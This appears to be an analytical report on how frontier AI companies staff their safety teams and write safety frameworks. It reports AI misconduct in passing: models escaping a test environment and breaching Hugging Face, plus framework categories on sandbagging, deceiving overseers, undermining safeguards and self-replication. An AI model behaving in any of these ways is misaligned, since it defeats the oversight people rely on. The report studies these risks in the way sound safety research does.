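| Security | Jason Clinton (2023): security engineering at Google | Dane Stuckey (2024): security chief at Palantir, a data-analysis contractor | Four Flynn (2025): security chief at Uber |
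| Threat intelligence | Jacob Klein (2025), within the Safeguards team | Ben Nimmo (2024): investigator of online propaganda at Meta | Sandra Joyce (2025), in Google's company-wide group: US Air Force Reserve officer |
| Misuse safeguards | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research until February 2026: machine learning | Saachi Jain (2026): machine learning | Anca Dragan (2024): robotics |
| Capability testing | Logan Graham (2025): machine learning, then advice to the UK government | Subject leads under Jain (2026) | Part of Rohin Shah's group (2024) |
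| Alignment | Jan Leike (2024): alignment research at DeepMind and OpenAI | Mia Glaese (2026): chatbot training at DeepMind | Rohin Shah (2024): alignment research at Berkeley |
| Interpretability | Chris Olah, co-founder: machine learning at Google and OpenAI | Dan Mossing (2025): neuroscience | Neel Nanda (2025): mathematics, then research at Anthropic |

Biosecurity specialists work at these companies, but none appears in the table as head of a unit. In 2023, outside biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on Anthropic's first tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons. They worked under a team that a machine-learning researcher came to lead. Sharma's career also shows how loosely a person's training matches the threats they work on. He trained in machine learning at Oxford, and when he left Anthropic he listed a study of sycophancy and defences against AI-assisted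 bioterrorism among his projects there.

The companies place capability testing in different parts of the organisation. At Google DeepMind, the same group does capability testing and alignment research. Shah, Dragan and their colleague Sebastian Farquhar wrote in August 2024 that the group's executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic had put its Frontier Red Team under the policy department, led by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. OpenAI's testers now report to Jain, who, according to WIRED, reports to Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. So none of the three companies has put its testers under its security chief, although much of their testing checks whether models can help hackers.

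At Google DeepMind, alignment researchers decide how to test for misuse. If their background strongly affects how they design tests, their tests should look more like experiments on models, and less like investigations of criminals, than tests designed by former police or intelligence officers. Nobody has a set of tests by such officers to compare them with.

### Anthropic's founders and its national security advisers

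Anthropic is the best case for the view that founders' careers shape a company's risk work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, led research at OpenAI, and his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei oversaw safety and policy there. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others, a paper about accidents that machine-learning systems cause when their designers specify the wrong objective or train them badly. Dario Amodei then worked with Leike and others on training models from human preferences, which became a standard alignment method. Olah started Anthropic's interpretability work, continuing research he had begun elsewhere.

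The founders were known for their work on misaligned models, which fits Anthropic's early investment in alignment and interpretability. It fits less well with how soon the company took up misuse and theft and made outside adversaries central to its public case about AI risk. In July 2023 Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems might within two or three years help many more people carry out biological attacks. Anthropic's first safety framework, released that September, already treated the theft of model weights as a danger.

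In June 2025 Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington, joined the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. In August 2025 the company set up an advisory council on national security and the public sector, whose members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defence. These former officials can't have caused a concern that Anthropic had put in writing two years earlier, though they may have strengthened it.

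The appointments may also have been meant to help Anthropic sell to defence agencies. Fontaine's appointment came within days of Anthropic's launch of models for US national security agencies, and the council came about six weeks after a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A company that wants to sell to defence agencies has good reason to appoint people they trust, however seriously it takes the threat of espionage. The council only advises, and Anthropic has not published its advice, so the council's effect on spending is unknown.

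### Paul Nakasone and the fear of spies at OpenAI

Until February 2024, Paul Nakasone ran the US military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence. OpenAI appointed him to its board that June and gave him a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. If a single appointment can turn a company's attention to state-backed hackers, his background made this one especially likely to do so.

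But OpenAI had been dealing with outside attackers for more than a year. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal discussion forum and took details of the company's technology. According to The New York Times, executives told staff and the board but not the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In May, a month before Nakasone joined, OpenAI published a list of measures it thought would be needed to protect model weights.

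OpenAI's security did become much stricter afterwards. By July 2025, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scans to control access to certain rooms and blocked internet connections that hadn't been approved. The newspaper traced the faster pace of these changes to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Almost any board would have been alarmed by that, with or without Nakasone. He may have pressed for the changes or helped make them more thorough, but the board's discussions are private.

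His seat on the committee is also weaker evidence of a security mindset than it appears, because Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chaired the committee from September 2024, and it could delay a model's release over any safety concern.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

The best-known internal warning about Chinese espionage at OpenAI came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its alignment staff who had studied economics and mathematics. He worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights or key research secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after what he called a major security incident, and that HR then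 gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending three outside researchers a document about safety and security measures. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned.

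An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns but that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

The two accounts conflict on why he lost his job, and nobody has published the documents that would settle it. They agree that he raised the concern and that the company did not accept his assessment. The case is evidence against a simple link between profession and threat model, because a researcher hired to work on the risk of misaligned models thought his employer was neglecting espionage. It also fits poorly with the idea that fear of foreign theft dominated OpenAI's risk work in 2023.

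Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported another, later set of dismissals, this time over alleged disclosures to an outside AI safety group.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Spread evenly, that would have been 5 per cent of that compute each year, and a shrinking share of the company's total as it acquired more chips. By the end of the year, the team was one of three main divisions working on risk. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Superalignment worked on systems more capable than people, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of the most advanced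 models.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team ten months after forming it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Leike publicly explained that he left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders for some time about the company's core priorities. He said his team had at times struggled to get compute for its research. The Verge covered his best-known charge, which concerned the company's safety culture as a whole, in *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. His list of what that required began with security and monitoring, and also included preparedness,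 resistance to attacks, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a statement the next day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that OpenAI had laid the foundations for safely releasing increasingly capable systems, and that nobody yet had a proven plan for reaching AGI. As more safety researchers left that summer, Fortune (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

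Leike's complaint and Aschenbrenner's memo make commercial incentive a better explanation of the alignment team's fate than a threat model centred on spies. Leike complained that products were taking resources from both alignment and security. If OpenAI had cut alignment because it feared outside adversaries more, he should have complained that security was taking his team's resources.

Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. The team's most powerful supporter had therefore lost most of his influence six months before the team was dissolved. It is hard to know whether a team with the same funding would have survived under a leader in a stronger position. Some alignment work at OpenAI continued. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility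 for it but left for Anthropic in August 2024.

### A small team with a large name

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news in February 2026, reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. This was a different job from Superalignment's, although the team's name suggests a replacement and Gizmodo described it as what seemed to be the successor. The team had seven staff. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and the others moved to other teams.

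The more technical description has some support. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", though that phrase could describe either research or communications work. The team's small size and Achiam's next title suggest that it did little of the research that Superalignment had done. Its closure is therefore better evidence of how much OpenAI valued having a separate team to speak for its mission than of how much it spent on the risk of misaligned models. Achiam resigned five months after the team was disbanded.

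### An alignment researcher takes over at OpenAI

A better test of professional background began in July 2026, when OpenAI put all its safety teams under Glaese, until then its head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the outgoing head of safety systems, had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that his remit had included both alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. Stan counted the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a head of research.

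Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave staff a practical reason. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), he said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics might answer that safety staff who report to the head of research will find it harder to stop research. Both could be true, because staff who are closely involved in research may spot problems earlier but also face more pressure to let the work continue.

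Within weeks the Preparedness team changed too. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The disagreement is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, moved to studying what might happen if AI systems improve themselves.

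The Next Web warned that under the new arrangement no single team could see all the risks together. The Federal Reserve's failure to connect defaults, securities and banks before 2008 is some reason to take that warning seriously. The article also gave the opposing argument, that a central risk office can end up recording warnings no one acts on, while specialists who work alongside the engineers can act on them. Jain, as the specialists' common manager, may partly address the first concern if she has the time and authority to combine their findings.

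If Glaese's background matters, OpenAI's risk work should have shifted towards the model's own behaviour after July, and there is some sign that it did. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides the company's safety work into three stages. The first is containing models during research, and the second is testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour inside the company. Misuse appears only in the third stage, release to customers, alongside misalignment.

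Before OpenAI reorganised Preparedness, however, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Almost any head of safety would have written more about containment after that. OpenAI's leaders may also have promoted an alignment researcher because they already expected the model to become the main problem. Internal budgets from before and after July would help to separate these explanations, but they are not public.

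Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) linked a wave of executive departures from OpenAI that summer to a new business strategy ahead of a planned public share sale. The article listed the exits of Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal, and said that the alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation. One source called the executive departures an overdue removal of underperformers, which may be accurate for some of the executives but only a convenient explanation for the exits of others.

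David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed a culture in which the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. Like Leike two years earlier, Robinson objected that the company gave safety too little weight relative to speed, and neither accused it of focusing on the wrong adversary.

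### A shared community behind the alignment teams

The heads of alignment and interpretability at the three companies know one another's work, and several have worked for more than one of the companies. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines the wider network they belong to. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's central ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to human survival.

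Ahmed and her co-authors studied four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, these support one another. For example, a student reads about catastrophic AI risk in a campus group, takes career advice from people who share the concern, joins an AI company, then reads and writes research on the same forums. Members also take jobs at universities and policy organisations, which spreads their ideas beyond the companies.

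*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture and heavy reliance on personal trust. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related concern, that a field with its own intellectual institutions may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its burdens. If so, agreement among alignment staff should count as weaker evidence, even when they work at different companies.

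The study can't show that this community changed any company's budget. It was designed to describe how the community maintains itself, and it deliberately leaves out most neighbouring groups, such as researchers on AI's present-day harms. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell which habits are peculiar to AI safety, since most young scientific fields have close networks, common jargon and favourite funders.

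The way the study was reviewed also calls for some caution. It appeared in a special issue about power in the AI industry. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise, which he thought unfair. Reviewers less sympathetic to the issue's theme might have questioned more closely how uniform the community is.

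Ahmed gave Hendrix some evidence that the community is less uniform than its critics suppose. She became interested in it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors who took the money treated it as an ordinary research grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Other people told her that they disagreed with parts of effective altruism but liked the people involved. Membership is therefore a poor guide to what someone believes, and an even poorer one to which risk they would fund first. Aschenbrenner, for example, worked at the Future Fund before he went to OpenAI and wrote his memo about spies.

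Another contributor to the issue, Émile Torres, made a much stronger claim to Hendrix. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements before becoming a critic, argued that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do, because their founders were moved by visions of superintelligence. That is a plausible account of why the companies exist, but it doesn't explain how they choose between risks, since founders with similar ideas built companies that have treated their alignment teams very differently.

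Because researchers move between the companies, those differences are harder to trace to any leader's background. After OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, Leike joined Anthropic within the month to lead similar work, and Schulman followed in August. Both alignment researchers went to Anthropic because it already valued their work, and left OpenAI partly because, in Leike's judgement, it did not. A count of alignment researchers at the two companies in late 2024 would have shown a clear link between staff backgrounds and company priorities, but in these two cases the priorities came first.

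## How the threat model is written into safety frameworks

A company's safety framework is a better guide to what it will do about a risk than its leaders' careers, because the framework ties particular risks to particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies tied their early safeguards mainly to human adversaries. They added the risk of misaligned models later, and mostly in weaker terms. This is partly because testers can measure what a model could do for an attacker more easily than what it would do on its own.

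### From a named risk to a safeguard

The companies' frameworks share much of their structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes among the recurring features conditions for halting development and tests designed not to underestimate a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document, illustrates the usual sequence for biological weapons:

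1. OpenAI puts the risk on its list. It makes biological and chemical ability a "tracked category" because it sees a route from there to severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.
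3. It tests the model. Automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the scores pass a level set in advance, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials.
4. It applies the safeguards attached to the threshold. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development and against misuse before release. At Critical, it must halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

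The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership takes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

Each step depends on the one before, so a risk that is missing from the list gets no threshold, required test or condition on release. For example, OpenAI listed persuasion as a tracked risk in 2023 and removed it in 2025. Since then, a model could become far better at changing people's minds without triggering any safeguard under the framework. A poor result on persuasion no longer counts against a launch as a poor result on biological weapons does, though OpenAI still bans political manipulation with its products and investigates influence operations.

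### Anthropic's first two and a half years

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. As GovAI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

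The 2023 policy did include a danger from the model itself. A model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means surviving and copying itself without human help, would have triggered the third level, ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had set the original threshold partly to have "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It later came to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 protections.

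Part of the reason is that Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop customers and thieves, although some would also hinder a misaligned model. The ASL-3 plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), which date from the same month, describe four layers of protection for the product: access controls, filters that read requests and answers in real time, slower checks for suspicious use, and a procedure for fixing newly found jailbreaks (tricks that get past the safeguards). A separate list covers security measures, including approval by more than one person for access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of the offices for listening devices.

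In May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to its ASL-3 security standard that is unusually direct evidence of a threat model determining a safeguard. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Its main fear about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by an employee. Its main fear about automated AI research was that models would sabotage work inside the company, and most versions of that scenario don't require theft.

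The reasoning is coherent, but the timing suggests another motive. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Both explanations may be true, since a company under pressure to launch has more reason to notice requirements that its threat models don't support.

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, published in October 2025, acknowledged that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far applied mainly to human misuse. By then the policy did contain one requirement that addressed misalignment. Once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify in writing the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

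In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Although the written trigger for a sabotage report had not been met, Anthropic published one because it had promised at the previous launch to do so for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

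This history suggests that founders' fears alone do not determine what a safety framework covers. Anthropic's founders were known for research on misaligned models, yet for more than two years most of the binding safeguards in their policy addressed misuse by customers and model theft. The founders may have judged that the models of the time were too weak to do serious harm on their own, and they may also have had no good way to define a threshold for misalignment.

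### What version 3.4 promises for each risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company said it couldn't commit to following the recommendations by itself. It argued that if one careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

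Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections or better, including filters at least as robust as its first ones, vetted access, bug bounties and weight security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights |
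| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can stand in for scarce world-class experts | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk in regular Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
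| Automated research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development; alignment assessments; better internal red-teaming; outside review | Strong arguments about attackers backed by top states, malicious employees up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic names protections it will keep running for known weapons, while its main promise for misaligned systems is to publish an account of the situation. Outsiders can test a filter by trying to get past it, and Anthropic pays people to do so. It is much harder for outsiders to check the company's account of how its models behave internally.

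The promise to give an account still constrains Anthropic somewhat, because the company must either keep its later practice in line with what a Risk Report describes or record how it departed from it. Its August 2026 Risk Report has more than sixty pages on misalignment. Anthropic also expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on misalignment and known weapons, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet either.

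Anthropic's policy lists its most concrete measures against a misaligned model under automated research. They include using AI to search the development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The policy ties these measures to a model's research ability, but a model might be able to sabotage its successors well before it could automate a research laboratory. Anthropic may well use such measures before then.

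None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the policy requires no safeguards specifically for a model that can break into Chrome or Linux, as Anthropic's research model did in 2026. Anthropic says the policy covers only its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and the company still has a team that looks for hackers among its customers. A framework therefore doesn't show every risk a company spends money on.

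### A threshold that was hard to pin down

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how difficult it can be to define a danger that lies in the model. A company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

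Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company moving at double speed makes that gain in one year.

Applying this test requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, because the overall trend might continue.

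Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document stating that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

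Crossing the threshold brings few obligations. Anthropic must get an outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model. It must delay development only in certain situations that involve competitors, for example if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had kept the right to pause at any time, so the pause is weak evidence that the threshold required it. The pause doesn't reveal a dominant threat model either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, presents misuse and loss of control side by side as dangers that depend on developers' choices.

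### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It also promised to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

Version 2, from April 2025, has three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A second list holds "research categories", which OpenAI studies but for which it has set no High or Critical thresholds:

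- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI can't fully study without classified information

All of these except the weapons concern what a model might do on its own or how it might defeat oversight, so OpenAI had put most of the abilities that make misalignment dangerous on the list with weaker obligations. It said the threat models for autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough for tracking. Officials gave a similar reason for leaving fire out of nuclear damage estimates, but OpenAI, unlike them, committed to improving the science. When OpenAI announced another rewrite sixteen months later, it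 had still not moved any of the five to the tracked list.

### Did only hacking ability trigger misalignment safeguards?

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention that version 2 gave to misaligned models used inside the company. In his view, the old framework had just one "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment. But he objected that cybersecurity was the only category in the new version that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

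The requirements at the High threshold support his objection.

| Tracked category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

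OpenAI singled out cybersecurity because a model with strong hacking skills might escape its sandbox or evade its monitors, and the company would then lose track of every other risk. That is a good reason to include cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain the entry for self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks partly because it could make AI systems harder for people to control. Even so, the company required only security controls for self-improvement at the High level.

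Two other passages in the framework weaken the objection. If a model has long-range autonomy and reaches High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment, which it calls a "potential response". At Critical, OpenAI's approach has to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. So Stein-Perlman was right about the firm requirements at High, which was the only level that mattered until the summer of 2026.

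The wording caused a dispute when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had not implemented the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, and OpenAI chooses safeguards by working out how the risk could come about. But the neighbouring list of safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading also made a firm requirement depend on long-range autonomy, an ability for which the company had set no threshold. A company that reads its framework this way can leave out a safeguard because it has not shown that the danger exists,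 even if it has not shown this because it lacks a good test.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to reports that one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to signs that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

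OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a plan to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The company had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Under version 2 of the framework, most firm requirements began when OpenAI prepared to release a model or use it widely inside the company. The new approach would also apply during training, which matters much more for the risk of a misaligned model than for criminal misuse by customers.

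OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December 2026. In version 2, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached that threshold first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold under the existing framework and set out the safeguards for it.

Other documents have filled some of the gap. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, committed the company to tracking and disclosing cases of misalignment and came with six reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September. Safety cases, which are also used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI argued that it should prepare this type of documentation before continuing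 any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called its guidelines early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI's threat model has therefore changed faster than its main framework. Anyone who read only version 2 of the framework in late 2026 would have underestimated how much the company was doing about misalignment. But guidelines in articles are easier to drop than conditions in a framework, and the guidelines don't give the Safety Advisory Group a threshold to apply.

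### Five other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks. The table compares versions from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

| Company and version | Misuse | Weight security | Misalignment | Action at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | A recommended level for each threshold, highest for automated AI research | Exploratory thresholds for a model's ability to undermine human control | Review of a safety case before release, and before large internal use for some research abilities; monitoring of the model's reasoning |
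| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Tight access and protection against theft at the two highest risk levels | None | At High, no release; at Critical, stop development |
| xAI (August 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | Loss of control, with a limit on how often the model lies in a test | Filters and further safeguards; scores must stay within set limits for release |
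| Microsoft (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Stricter as the risk level rises | No separate category; "advanced autonomy" covers part of it | Safeguards before release; pause if the company can't reduce the risk enough |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Security measures for models above a threshold | No separate category; automated AI research covers part of it | No release without appropriate safeguards |

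All five companies list biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies copy one another, so this agreement doesn't necessarily mean that five groups of experts independently reached the same conclusion. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

The companies differ more over misalignment, so their treatment of it is better evidence of their own threat models. Google DeepMind, where alignment researchers also run the capability tests, has specific thresholds for a model that might undermine human control. Amazon worries about automated AI research largely because it could speed up work on weapons and hacking, so it treats a possible danger from the model mainly as a danger from people. Staffing may explain the difference between the frameworks, though two companies are far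 too few to establish that.

Listing a risk in the framework also doesn't guarantee a serious plan for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. None got better than a D for existential safety, which included their plans for keeping control of human-level AI, even though some of them listed loss of control in their frameworks.

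### How a risk gets onto the list

For version 2, OpenAI published the five criteria that a risk must meet before the company will track it:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which the ability could lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm reaches the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
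- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or can't prevent it once the process has begun.

Meta's list has close equivalents of all of these except the separate requirement for measurability. Meta instead asks for a threat scenario it can simulate, which has much the same effect.

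Biological terrorism easily meets all five criteria. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned model would clearly be severe and new, and permanent loss of control is irremediable almost by definition. Slower harms fit the criteria less well. If people gradually handed over decisions to AI systems, it would be hard to say when the harm occurred, and each step might look reversible.

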